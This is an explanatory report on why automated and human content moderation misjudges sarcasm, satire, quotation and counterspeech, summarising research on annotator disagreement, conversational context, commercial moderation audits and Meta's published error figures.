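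Authors and readers often disagree about whether a text is sarcastic. For *iSarcasm* (2019), Oprea and Magdy collected tweets that their authors had labelled as sarcastic or not, then had three outsiders label the 459 tweets in the test set. By majority vote, the outsiders recognised 61 of the 87 sarcastic tweets. They also called 50 sincere tweets sarcastic, which was 45% of all the tweets they labelled sarcastic. A classifier that copied these readers perfectly would miss 30% of the intended sarcasm.

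Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, compared people with classifiers on 1,400 English texts that the authors had labelled:

| Who judged | Sarcastic texts recognised (of 200) | Sincere texts called sarcastic (of 1,200) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of five readers | 161 | 164 |
| Best classifier | 128 | 95 |

Abu Farha and colleagues write that people did better than the classifier on both sarcastic and sincere texts, but by their own counts the classifier made fewer mistakes on the sincere ones. On F1 for sarcasm, which reflects both missed sarcasm and sincere texts wrongly labelled sarcastic, the readers' majority vote scored 0.613 and the classifier 0.605. Readers scored individually got 0.523. Comparing two versions of a text was much easier for people. When they saw a sarcastic text beside its author's sincere rewording, the majority picked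 the sarcastic one 97% of the time.

*Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) reports that a person's earlier posts helped predict when they meant to be sarcastic, but not when outside readers would think they were.

The label a moderator needs depends on the rule. The writer's own label is the better guide if the rule concerns what the writer meant, although someone accused of abuse has a reason to say it was a joke. If the rule concerns the effect on other people, a joke that most readers take as a sincere attack may still break it.

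### How often readers disagree

Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as kappa, which is 1 if readers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The three outsiders in *iSarcasm* reached only 0.36 to 0.39. *Yor-Sarc* (2026) cites 0.56 to 0.62 for earlier English collections and reports 0.77 for its own Yoruba texts, so low agreement isn't inevitable. In *SarcasTraps*, agreement on a similar measure was 0.66 for sarcasm and 0.76 for hate speech, although the same three people labelled both.

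*Perspectives in Play* (2025) reports that readers disagreed about 66% of the posts in EPIC, a collection of English social media replies labelled for irony, compared with 46% in a collection of abusive language. EPIC had nearly five readers per post and the other collection about three, so each EPIC post had more chances for a reader to disagree.

Accuracy figures can hide these difficulties. *Was that Sarcasm?* (Shaheen and Arora, 2024) puts average human accuracy at 81.6%, but a program that labelled every tweet in the *iSarcasm* test set sincere would be right 81% of the time without recognising any sarcasm.

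Low scores are also weaker evidence of model error when people disagree about the right answer. Hong and colleagues' annotators had to revise 343 of their questions, and the models answered only 30% to 40% of those correctly. People answered only 64% correctly, so some of the models' "mistakes" may be defensible interpretations.

When readers disagree about whether a comment is sarcastic, researchers can keep every reader's answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a research competition that supplied individual ratings of sarcasm from 1 to 6 and individual judgements of irony in nine languages. A classifier trained on such data could predict which comments readers will disagree about, and a newspaper could send those comments to a person instead of removing them automatically.

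### Satire rules that ask for intent

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy has a satire exception, under which Meta may allow a post that would otherwise break the rules if the writer satirises the offending parts, or attributes them to somebody else, "in order to mock or criticise them". The exception therefore depends on the writer's intent. Meta lists it among the rules that need extra information or context to enforce, and warns in the same policy that it may remove quoted hate speech if the speaker's intention is unclear.

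The 2021 *“Two buttons” meme* decision by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, shows how hard satire can be to judge. A Facebook user had posted a cartoon of a sweating figure with a Turkish flag for a face, who had to choose between two buttons labelled "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." Two moderators found that the post broke Meta's rules, but each cited a different rule.

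Most of the Board's members thought the cartoon was plainly mocking the Turkish government for holding both positions. They pointed out that people use this meme to expose contradictions, that the flag showed whose views these were, and that the user had added a "thinking face" emoji, which people often use sarcastically. A minority thought the user might agree with the statements. The Board still couldn't agree after commissioning outside research on the political and cultural background, so a classifier's developers would struggle to choose the correct label.

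The Oversight Board told Meta to publish its satire exception, which had been secret, and to give moderators the time and local knowledge to apply it. In its reply, Meta (2023) said experts and comedians had advised it that "intent is key" but hard to assess, and that the target of a joke is often a clue. Meta promised to give its regional and specialist teams a way to assess satire, but said it could not immediately extend this to ordinary moderators. It later reported that it had carried out the recommendation on reviewing satire, but according to the Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) decision, nobody outside the company can verify this because Meta published no further information.

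Most reviewers may not be allowed to judge intent. In a case about its rules on dangerous organisations, Meta told the Oversight Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent, because decisions are then less subjective and easier to scale. In another case, the Board said that specialists may assess intent once a reviewer escalates a post to them. Users had reported the post in that case 397 times, but no reviewer escalated it. Meta eventually decided that it should have removed the post.

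Many users whose posts are removed for hate speech say they were joking. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against such removals, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). Eight in ten of the people appealing used a new option to explain their post, and a third of those chose "it was a joke". That is nearly two million appeals in a month, though the Board doesn't report how many were justified.

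Humour can also hide hate. The same paper describes a Polish post with a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag and a caption about "curtains that hang themselves". Meta's automated systems missed both the reference to suicide and the statement in the user's profile that they were transphobic.

To apply Meta's exception, a classifier would have to find the offending words, identify whose views they express, and determine whether the post mocks those views or the people they attack. For the two-buttons cartoon, it would need to interpret the picture and text together, recognise the meme and have information about the Turkish government's position. For the sniper song at Naked Capitalism, it would need to recognise that the singer is a character.

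An LLM moderator may already have much of this background knowledge. But it can only infer intent from evidence, and sometimes that evidence isn't in the post. Besides answering "allowed" or "not allowed", it would therefore need the option of sending unclear cases to someone with the authority and time to judge intent. When the Board asked for more escalation of possible satire, Meta warned that this could slow down reviews and take specialists' time away from the most severe violations.

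## Experiments that add or remove the surrounding text

The parent message, the one a commenter is replying to, often shows what the commenter meant. On Reddit, somebody wrote "A brick is more effective" in reply to a comment about hitting a woman with a chair. Without the parent message, the reply could be advice about propping a door open.

Researchers can measure how much the parent comment matters by asking people to judge the same reply with and without it. They can also give a classifier the parent comment and count its mistakes. These experiments measure different things, because a classifier may not make good use of text that would change a person's judgment.

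### How often people change their verdict

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two groups of crowdworkers judge 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the parent message and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group judged each comment. The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were judged toxic only with the context and four only without it.

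In one exchange, an editor worried that people might misinterpret a flame above a gay pride emblem, and someone replied by asking how: "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" People who saw only the reply considered it toxic, but those who also saw the editor's comment did not.

Thirteen comments are too few to show whether context usually makes comments look better or worse. If both were equally likely, nine or more of the 13 would still look worse about 13% of the time. In a larger sample, people judged 10,000 comments alone and 10,000 different ones in context, and called 59 of the first set and 151 of the second toxic, a difference too large to be chance. But the researchers had started asking people whether the parent comment was more or less toxic than the one they were judging, to make them read the parent, and that question may have made them look harder for toxicity.

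In news comments, by contrast, context lowered toxicity scores more often than it raised them. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) used 10,000 random comments. Ten people had already rated each comment without its parent, the comment it replied to, and five new people rated it with the parent shown. The yes-or-no verdict changed for 5.3% of the comments, almost the same share as on Wikipedia. The toxicity score, meaning the share of raters who called a comment toxic, fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. One reply asked whether another commenter was "just revealing your innate bigotry and racism". Seven in ten raters called it toxic on its own, but none did after reading the parent, which accused foreigners of coming to ruin the environment.

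Part of that difference in direction may come from the number of raters. Suppose 5% of people would call certain comments toxic, whether or not they saw the parent. At least one of ten raters will often call such a comment toxic, while a group of five will more often agree that it is harmless. The score would then fall for about 31% of these comments and rise for about 21%, even though context had no effect. The real imbalance was larger, so the number of raters doesn't explain all of it.

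Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowdworkers judge 8,018 tweets, each shown with every earlier tweet in the thread that could still be retrieved. About three months later, the same pool of crowdworkers judged the tweets alone. They called 800 tweets abusive in context and 1,472 abusive without it. The paper gives only these totals, so at least 672 verdicts (8.4%) changed, and more if context also made some tweets look abusive.

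Swearing explains much of the difference. The correlation between swear words and a verdict of "abusive" was 0.77 for tweets alone and 0.39 for tweets in context. Sarcasm also contributed. One user wrote "Yeah. Those damn victims...they're the worst!" under a report about a university trustee's limited sympathy for abuse victims, and without the report the comment could pass for sincere contempt.

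This study probably overstates how often a tweet that looks abusive alone turns out not to be abusive in context. Menini and colleagues started from an older collection and could retrieve 55% of its non-abusive tweets but only 39% of its abusive ones. If users and Twitter had removed the worst abuse, what remained would include a larger share of friendly swearing, which is likely to look harmless in context.

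Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) found the largest effect, in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*. They had people label 6,846 Reddit comments as hate, counter-hate (their term for counterspeech) or neutral. Different people labelled the comments with and without the parent comment, and 38.3% of the labels changed. In one example, a man complained that the women he dealt with at work were stupid and hateful, and somebody replied, "Maybe you're an a\*\*hole if they treat you like that?" The reply looked like hate on its own and like counter-hate in context.

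Almost half of the label changes were between counter-hate and neutral, which wouldn't matter to a moderator who only removes hate. By calculation from the paper's table, seeing the parent comment led people to change the label to hate for about 12% of all comments and from hate to another label for about 9%. The paper's text describes these changes in the opposite direction, but that doesn't fit the totals elsewhere in the paper.

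### Why the results range from 5% to 38%

The studies differ most in how the researchers chose the messages:

| Study | Messages | Verdicts that changed | "Abusive" verdicts that context removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Random Wikipedia comments | 5.2% | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Xenos and colleagues | Random news comments | 5.3% | Not reported |
| Menini and colleagues | Tweets in threads, from a collection with a lot of abuse | At least 8.4% | At least 46% |
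| Yu and colleagues | Reddit comments that contain a hate word or reply to one | 38.3% (about 21% for hate or not hate) | About 36% |

Most randomly sampled comments are harmless with or without context, so adding or removing it can change few verdicts. Searching for hate words finds many more comments that people could read as either harmful or harmless.

Xenos and colleagues tested how the choice of comments affects the measured rate of context dependence. They trained a model to predict which comments depend on context and used it to choose 250 from a collection of two million. By a looser definition that didn't require the verdict to change, 39.6% of these depended on context, compared with 17.2% of 250 chosen at random from the same collection. The procedure was otherwise the same, so the choice of comments alone more than doubled the rate.

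The last column is more useful for judging wrong flags, because a moderation system acts only on comments that look abusive. The studies largely agree that between a third and a half of the messages that people considered abusive on their own no longer seemed abusive in context. So although context rarely changes how people judge comments overall, it often does for the ones a moderator has to decide about.

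These shares are rough, and the Wikipedia figure is based on only 11 comments. Some verdicts would also change if a second group judged the same comments without context, but none of the four studies measured how many. Menini and colleagues' data offer a hint. In the older collection, 1,931 of their 8,018 tweets were classed as abusive or hateful, while their own annotators, also working without context, classed 1,472 that way. The count fell by about a quarter with no context added, although the instructions had also changed.

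None of the four studies showed people a news article. Readers of a comment section usually have the article in front of them, so these results may understate how much context they use.

### When the parent helps a classifier

Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave several classifiers the parent comment along with the comment being judged and found no reliable improvement. They measured how often a classifier rated a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the parent raised Perspective's result from 79.3% to 81.9% and that of a version of BERT from 78.1% to 81.7%. Neither gain was statistically significant, and networks that the researchers trained to process the parent separately showed no consistent gain.

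That is weak evidence that context is useless to classifiers. The 10,000 comments labelled in context included only 151 toxic ones, which left about 90 for each round of training and 30 for each test, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Even in a bigger test, a large gain on comments that depend on context would barely change the average if those comments, such as quotations, were rare.

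Another obstacle is that Perspective was trained on labels from people who had not seen the parent comment. If they labelled the reply "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" toxic, a classifier that imitated them perfectly would still flag it.

Xenos and colleagues found that attaching the parent comment made no visible difference to Perspective's average error over all 10,000 comments. Among the comments that depended on context, those whose human score had shifted by at least 0.2 when raters saw the parent, the error was clearly smaller with the parent attached, though still high.

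Perspective may not have interpreted the conversation any better. People usually rated these comments less toxic in context, so anything that lowered Perspective's scores would have brought them closer to the human ones, and attaching almost any harmless text might have lowered them. The researchers also tested artificial parent comments, some toxic and some not, but published no figures that would show whether this explains the result.

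Length is a further complication. The average parent had about 69 words and the average comment 57, or roughly 700 characters together. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters. If that limit already applied in 2021 and the parent came first, Perspective would not have scored the end of many comments.

Menini and colleagues reported that context made classification much harder. Their best classifier had an F1 of 0.893 on single tweets and at most 0.766 with context. But they scored the first result against labels made without context and the second against labels made with it, so the comparison can't show whether context helped the classifier. The lower score probably reflects a weaker link between swearing and abuse in the labels made with context, since a classifier that mostly detects swear words will agree more with people who see single tweets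 than with people who see the thread. Giving the classifier the whole thread instead of just the previous tweet made no significant difference, so the extra text brought at least as much noise as useful information.

Yu and colleagues were more likely to find a benefit from context, because many of their comments depended on it and their labels came from people who had seen the parent comment. Given the parent, their classifier caught 62% of the hate instead of 55%, and 56% of its hate flags were correct either way. Its F1 for counter-hate rose from 0.38 to 0.44. Averaged over all three labels, F1 rose only from 0.58 to 0.61, which the paper does not mark as significant. The significant gains came from versions that had both the parent and extra training, so they can't be attributed to context alone.

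The researchers also examined the mistakes that were corrected by adding the parent comment. In 48% of them, the reply alone didn't contain enough information, and 19% involved sarcasm or irony. But the parent comment could also cause mistakes. One comment swore at a woman "and her cronies", and somebody replied, "I have lost all respect for her." People labelled the reply neutral, but the best classifier labelled it hate. Yu and colleagues suspect that the reply's agreement with the parent comment influenced the classifier.

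Albanyan and Blanco (2022), in *Pinpointing Fine-Grained Relationships between Hateful Tweets and Replies*, also report "modest improvements" from giving a classifier the hateful tweet along with the reply. They studied 5,652 replies and found that 38% of those opposing the hateful tweet attacked the person who posted it. Even if a classifier recognised every such reply as counterspeech, a site's owner would still have to decide whether the site's rule against insults applies.

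### What joining messages does to the score

The simplest way to give a classifier context is to paste the messages together. Suppose a reader under the cycle-lane article writes "Cyclists are turnip-brains", and two others reply:

- "What a horrible thing to say."
- "Every single one of them."

Suppose one reply objects to an insult in the parent comment and another agrees with it. A classifier that sees only the replies will probably accept both, though it should flag the second. If the operator pastes the parent comment in front of each reply, both texts contain the insult. A classifier that reacts mainly to the worst phrase will then give both high scores, so it will wrongly flag the reply that objects along with the one that agrees.

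The score now reflects the whole conversation, although the operator wants a decision about one reply. As with page-level scoring, the score can also be too low, because a long, polite parent comment can lower the score of an abusive reply.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial classifiers this way. The researchers started with 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. For each statement, GPT-4o wrote one hostile and one harmless conversation, each with a message before the statement and another after it. Human checkers discarded the unrealistic conversations, leaving 4,302. Six people rated each item, three of them from the group the statement was about. The researchers used those three people's ratings as the correct answer.

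Suvarna and colleagues joined the three messages into one text for Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. They gave the language models the messages under separate headings, with an instruction to judge only the statement.

| Classifier | Correct, all test items | Correct, items with a conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective | 58.6% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 63.6% | 61.1% |
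| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ModelCitizens | 75.2% | 74.5% |

Every classifier did worse on items with a conversation, and the real gap is larger than it appears in the table because the first column includes those items. But the correct labels changed along with the input, as in Menini and colleagues' comparison, so the table shows that judging a statement within a conversation is harder. It doesn't show that a model does better if it ignores the conversation.

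Joining the messages did not produce many wrong flags. Suvarna and colleagues attribute the low F1 scores of Perspective (0.21) and OpenAI's service (0.32) to the harmful statements the two services missed. About 60% of the whole collection is harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about as often as Perspective. The researchers counted a Perspective score as a flag only if it was above 0.7, which probably contributed to the misses.

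These results combine hostile and harmless conversations. Separating them would show whether a harmless statement scores above the threshold because the text next to it is hostile. This is the error that matters most for a page with comments.

The harmless conversations could also have tested quotation. The instructions to GPT-4o suggested, for example, quoting the statement as a common misconception. But GPT-4o had to leave the statement unchanged as a separate comment, which makes the quotation less clear. In one conversation, somebody asks whether all Asians love kung fu films, and the next comment, "All asians love kung fu movies," looks like an answer rather than a quotation.

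Training on conversations raised Llama's accuracy on items with a conversation by 15 percentage points, compared with 11 over the whole test. Some of that gain may not carry over to real discussions. GPT-4o generated the conversations for both training and testing from the same two sets of instructions, so Llama could have learned to recognise hostile threads as GPT-4o writes them.

### Harmful sentences in long texts

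A newer language model could read the whole cycle-lane page at once. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested how well three small, freely available models (versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) find harmful sentences in long texts. The researchers mixed harmful and harmless sentences from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments into numbered lists, and the models had to return the numbers of the harmful ones. Most lists were between 600 and 6,000 tokens long, and the researchers repeated each condition 128 times with different sentences.

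When the models were given one sentence at a time, they flagged far too many. In the collection of toxic comments, 11% of the sentences were toxic, and Llama flagged 37%. It caught 98% of the toxic sentences, but only 28% of its flags were correct.

In a list, the models flagged a more realistic number of sentences but missed more of the harmful ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the surrounding sentences help a model estimate how many are harmful without showing it which ones. They found several influences on detection:

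- **Length:** The models caught a smaller share of the harmful sentences in longer lists. The same happened when the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones.
- **Position:** The models generally found harmful sentences best in the first third of a list and worst in the last third. Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two of the three collections.
- **Share of harmful text:** The models caught more of the harmful sentences when these made up more of the list. Performance on harmful and harmless sentences together was best when about a quarter were harmful.
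- **Explicitness:** Openly harmful sentences were easier to find than indirect ones. Qwen had the same difficulty with single sentences, catching 87% of the openly offensive ones in one test and 59% of the indirect ones.

The share of flags that were correct also fell as the researchers added harmless sentences. That happens whenever violations become rarer, so it doesn't show that the models got worse at distinguishing violations from harmless sentences.

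Comments on a news page usually come after the article, so these models would be most likely to miss a threat near the end of a long thread. The highest-score rule has the opposite problem, because each added comment makes a wrong flag more likely. But the sentences in these lists were unrelated, while a real thread has a subject and replies that may help a model. Larger models may also do better.

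### Can abuse nearby make harmless text look abusive?

Ghorbanpour and Fraser's lists also provide some evidence on whether models are more likely to flag a harmless sentence when it appears next to abuse. The models got worse at recognising harmless sentences when half of a list was harmful instead of a quarter. The researchers chose the harmless sentences at random, so the sentences themselves can't explain the change. The models seem to have become more likely to flag any sentence, harmful or not.

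If the same happens on real pages, a harmless comment would be more likely to be misjudged as harmful in an abusive thread than in a polite one. An article that quotes a lot of abuse could do the same to the comments below it. The experiment doesn't establish either, because it presented the harmful sentences to the models as items in a list, with no author quoting or condemning them.

A more direct test would keep one harmless comment fixed and change only the text before it. The comment could appear alone, after a neutral article, after an article that quotes abuse to condemn it, and after plain abuse. The three added texts should be equally long, so that length can't explain a difference. If the comment's score rose as much after the condemnation as after the abuse, the classifier would be reacting to the abusive words and ignoring that the article condemned them. When testing an LLM moderator,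 the researcher should also specify which text to judge, since a high score could otherwise be a correct judgment of the added text instead of the comment.

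## Audits and error figures from moderation systems in use

Many of the experiments on context used classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, or small language models that anyone can download. A newspaper is more likely to rent a ready-made moderation service from a large technology company. Social networks run their own systems, which outsiders can rarely test, so most figures on them come from the companies.

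### Five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five services between March and August 2024: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. They sent more than five million English-language queries, using texts from four research collections. Civil Comments has fairly long comments from news sites, and HateXplain has shorter posts with a lot of open hate. SBIC concentrates on implied stereotypes, and ToxiGen contains mostly indirect hate, much of it written by a language model.

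In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
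| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

One of these figures is probably a misprint. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so OpenAI's two error rates on them imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper gives 70%. If 70% is right, OpenAI missed about 54% of the hateful texts instead of 33%.

Amazon's service did best on news comments. Even so, on a site where one comment in twenty is toxic, most of its flags would be wrong. Out of 1,000 comments, it would catch 46 of the 50 toxic ones and wrongly flag 71 of the 950 harmless ones.

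Perspective missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, partly because of the threshold for flagging text. It scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one 83% of the time, and a lower threshold would have caught much more. On HateXplain, Google's service ranked the hateful text higher only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so no threshold could have made it accurate. Google sells the service for moderation but warns customers that they "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy".

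Perspective's good results on Civil Comments may also overstate its accuracy, because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, published that collection. Perspective ranked hateful texts above harmless ones 97% of the time there, but only 70% to 83% of the time on the other three collections. For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, the auditors kept only texts on which all the annotators agreed. This would have excluded any quotation that divided the annotators, though a moderation system has to classify such quotations in a real comment section.

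### How many of the wrong flags are counterspeech

The error rates above cover all kinds of harmless text together. To find out what the services were getting wrong, Hartmann and colleagues drew a sample of the mistakes on HateXplain and ToxiGen and sorted them by hand. The sample had 928 wrong flags and 1,086 misses. These are the main types among the wrong flags:

| Type of text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
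| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterspeech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Descriptive statement | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Neutral text that names a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Text with a slur | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Hateful after all, according to the auditors | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |

Like van Aken and colleagues' 17% for quotations, the first row gives a share of the mistakes, not an error rate. Suppose a service makes 1,000 wrong flags, 80 of them on counterspeech. It got 80% of the counterspeech wrong if the collection contained 100 pieces of it, but only 8% if the collection contained 1,000.

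Similar shares can also represent very different numbers of mistakes. Google's service wrongly flagged 77% of the harmless texts in HateXplain, and OpenAI's wrongly flagged 41%. Counterspeech made up 9% of Google's mistakes and 6% of OpenAI's, so Google's service probably flagged much more of it.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that all five services flag too much counterspeech. Every service did wrongly flag some counterspeech in the sample, but the sample doesn't show that they flag it more often than other harmless text, which is what HateCheck was built to test.

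The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. The auditors blanked out words to measure how much each contributed to a score, then used the results to decide why the service had gone wrong. They filed an otherwise neutral sentence under neutral texts if only the name of a group had raised its score. A polite objection to antisemitism could plausibly go there or under counterspeech. When two auditors independently sorted the same wrong flags, their agreement was a kappa of 0.61, excluding texts where either was unsure.

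The word scores suggest why articles about prejudice are at risk of being wrongly flagged, since a journalist can hardly report on homophobia, for example, without naming the people it targets. On ToxiGen, words such as "gay", "muslim" and "christians" made OpenAI's service more likely to flag acceptable texts, while "lucky" and "health" made it more likely to miss hateful ones. In another experiment, the auditors swapped the names of majority and minority groups in otherwise identical sentences. Sentences about gay people scored on average 0.24 higher than those about the majority group. With a threshold of 0.8, an increase of that size would cause a sentence that otherwise scored an acceptable 0.6 to be flagged.

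The worst case was Google's service on ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. The service flagged 385 of the 400 texts, although half of the 400 were harmless.

*Lost in Moderation* audits commercial moderation services, but it doesn't record what happened to anyone's posts. A newspaper using one of these services might choose a different threshold or have a person check each flag. The services may have changed since 2024.

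### Other outside audits

To find out whether a service treats quotations worse than other harmless text, an auditor has to compare its error rates on the two. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) makes a similar comparison for identity, measuring how much more often a service filters acceptable text about a group than acceptable text in general, across five services and seven collections of text. The same comparison would work for quotations. If a service flagged 30% of harmless quotations and 10% of other harmless comments, it would make 20 more wrong flags per 100 quotations than per 100 other comments.

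Language models treat slurs very differently. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, researchers Fasching and Lelkes gave moderation systems 1.3 million artificial sentences, a minority of them neutral or positive. Some of the positive sentences used a slur for a group while calling everyone in it great people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment.

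It isn't obvious which systems were right. Such a sentence uses the slur without quoting anybody, so a site that bans slurs could reasonably delete it. But a system that flags a friendly use of the slur may also flag a reader who repeats it to object. A publisher choosing between these services would want to test for this before switching, because they could flag very different numbers of comments in the same archive.

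### People who describe racism they experienced

People who report abuse they received have much the same problem as people who quote it. An account of a racist encounter often has to include what the other person said, and even without a quotation, writing about racism involves words that classifiers associate with abuse.

Researchers tested five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, on real posts from a neighbourhood social network. The algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism. Human users also disproportionately flagged these posts for removal.

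The human result makes the machine result harder to dismiss and the problem harder to fix. A company that checked its classifier against user reports would often find agreement and might mistake it for accuracy. Training the classifier on those reports would reproduce the same pattern. However, "disproportionately" only means more often than other posts, so it doesn't show what share of these accounts a platform would wrongly remove.

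In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who only witnessed this kind of suppression afterwards had a worse view of the community and of their place in it. The harm therefore extends beyond the person whose post is removed. Error rates don't measure this wider harm, because they count each wrong removal once, however many other users notice it.

The researchers also tried rewording the platform's guidelines. The new framing made people less likely to silence these accounts, whatever their politics, which suggests that some of the human flags came from how people understood the rule rather than from a fixed dislike of the posts. The trial only tested people, though. An LLM moderator also works from a written rule and might respond to better wording, but a classifier like Perspective doesn't take the rule as input, so its scores wouldn't change.

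### Meta's comparison with human reviewers

By June 2026, Meta had handed about half of its human review requests to language models. In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré, the company said its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations.

If the tests were fair, a 13% reduction in mistakes compared with human reviewers is a real improvement, and it counters the assumption that a human reviewer would have understood the joke. But a relative figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes the reviewers made. If they got 20 decisions in 100 wrong, a 13% reduction would still leave more than 17 wrong.

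The average also doesn't show whether errors on quotation and sarcasm rose or fell. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 on ordinary posts and 10 on posts that quote abuse or joke about it. A language model that makes 67 mistakes on the ordinary posts and 20 on the others makes 87 in total, which is 13% fewer, but it misreads quotations and jokes twice as often. Meta's figure is equally compatible with a model that eliminates all ten of the difficult mistakes and improves only slightly on the rest.

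Meta's new models may do better on difficult posts. Its older classifiers struggled with satire and changing language, and the new models are supposed to handle both better, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The GPT-4 results on counterspeech suggest that a language model can do well if the prompt explains the difference between using words and mentioning them. Meta has not made public whether its prompts do this.

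*Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) gives more detail about the company's early tests. The new systems caught twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught, and cut user reports of accounts impersonating the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. None of the results concerns hate speech, quotation or satire. A system can identify a fake shop from its web address and prices without judging whether a writer is sincere.

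Meta's error figures also depend on how it decides what counts as a mistake. Its models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online, citing the Financial Times. If people with the same training also supply the answers used to test the models, a model can score well by repeating their misreadings. For example, removing a sarcastic post would count as correct if reviewers usually take that post literally.

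Meta's employees describe much worse performance than its test results show. Staff told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. One called the change "really a mess". Users also find it harder to reach someone who can correct a decision, because some moderation teams have lost at least a third of their people. In its March announcement, Meta had promised systems that work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt to local slang. The complaint doesn't contradict that promise, since a system can process a language and still misread its jokes.

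The employees see cases that outsiders don't, but they have colleagues who lost their jobs to the new systems, and the published accounts contain no count of mistakes. Their complaint and Meta's average could both be correct if, for example, the system improved on millions of routine English posts but got worse on a smaller number of difficult ones in Turkish or Portuguese.

Some of the political examples in coverage of Meta's AI moderation are poor evidence of whether it misreads posts. bdnews24's account of the Guardian article, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), mentions a surge in account restrictions during political events in Brazil, the EU, Turkey and the US. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. Those counts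 don't separate misread posts from technical faults, waves of malicious reports or correct decisions. The group may also have heard about more cases as it became better known.

### What Meta's precision figures cover

Meta does publish one figure closer to an error rate. This is precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, it was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today. So up to one in ten removals on Facebook and up to about one in eight on Instagram were wrong.

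Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives mistaken removals as a share of all content that people produced in the quarter, which was hundreds of billions of items. It puts total removals at less than 1% of this content and mistaken removals at less than 0.1%. Even that small percentage could represent a large number of errors. If people posted 300 billion items, 0.1% would be 300 million wrongful removals in three months, though this is an upper limit because Meta says only "less than".

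Meta calculates precision by having people relabel samples of its enforcement decisions. It acknowledges that these labellers sometimes err, so it may use two per sample, with a third to settle disagreements. This catches slips of attention but works less well for jokes that most people misread, because when two labellers make the same mistake, they agree and the third never sees the post. If labellers judge a reply without seeing the thread, they may also confirm the removal of one that any regular reader would have understood.

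Wrongful removals can also rise for reasons unrelated to language. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that false positives more than doubled for "a very brief period" in late 2025 because of a bug. Someone who lost a satirical post during that period might reasonably have assumed that the classifier had misread it. The summary does not break down mistakes by type for any period, so it does not show how many involved quotations or jokes.

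A rise in precision doesn't necessarily mean that a system has become better at interpreting what people write, because the system could achieve it by removing only the most obvious abuse and leaving everything else up. Precision also doesn't measure how often harmless counterspeech gets removed. To calculate that, Meta would need to know how much counterspeech its users post, including what stays up.

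### Error rates under European law

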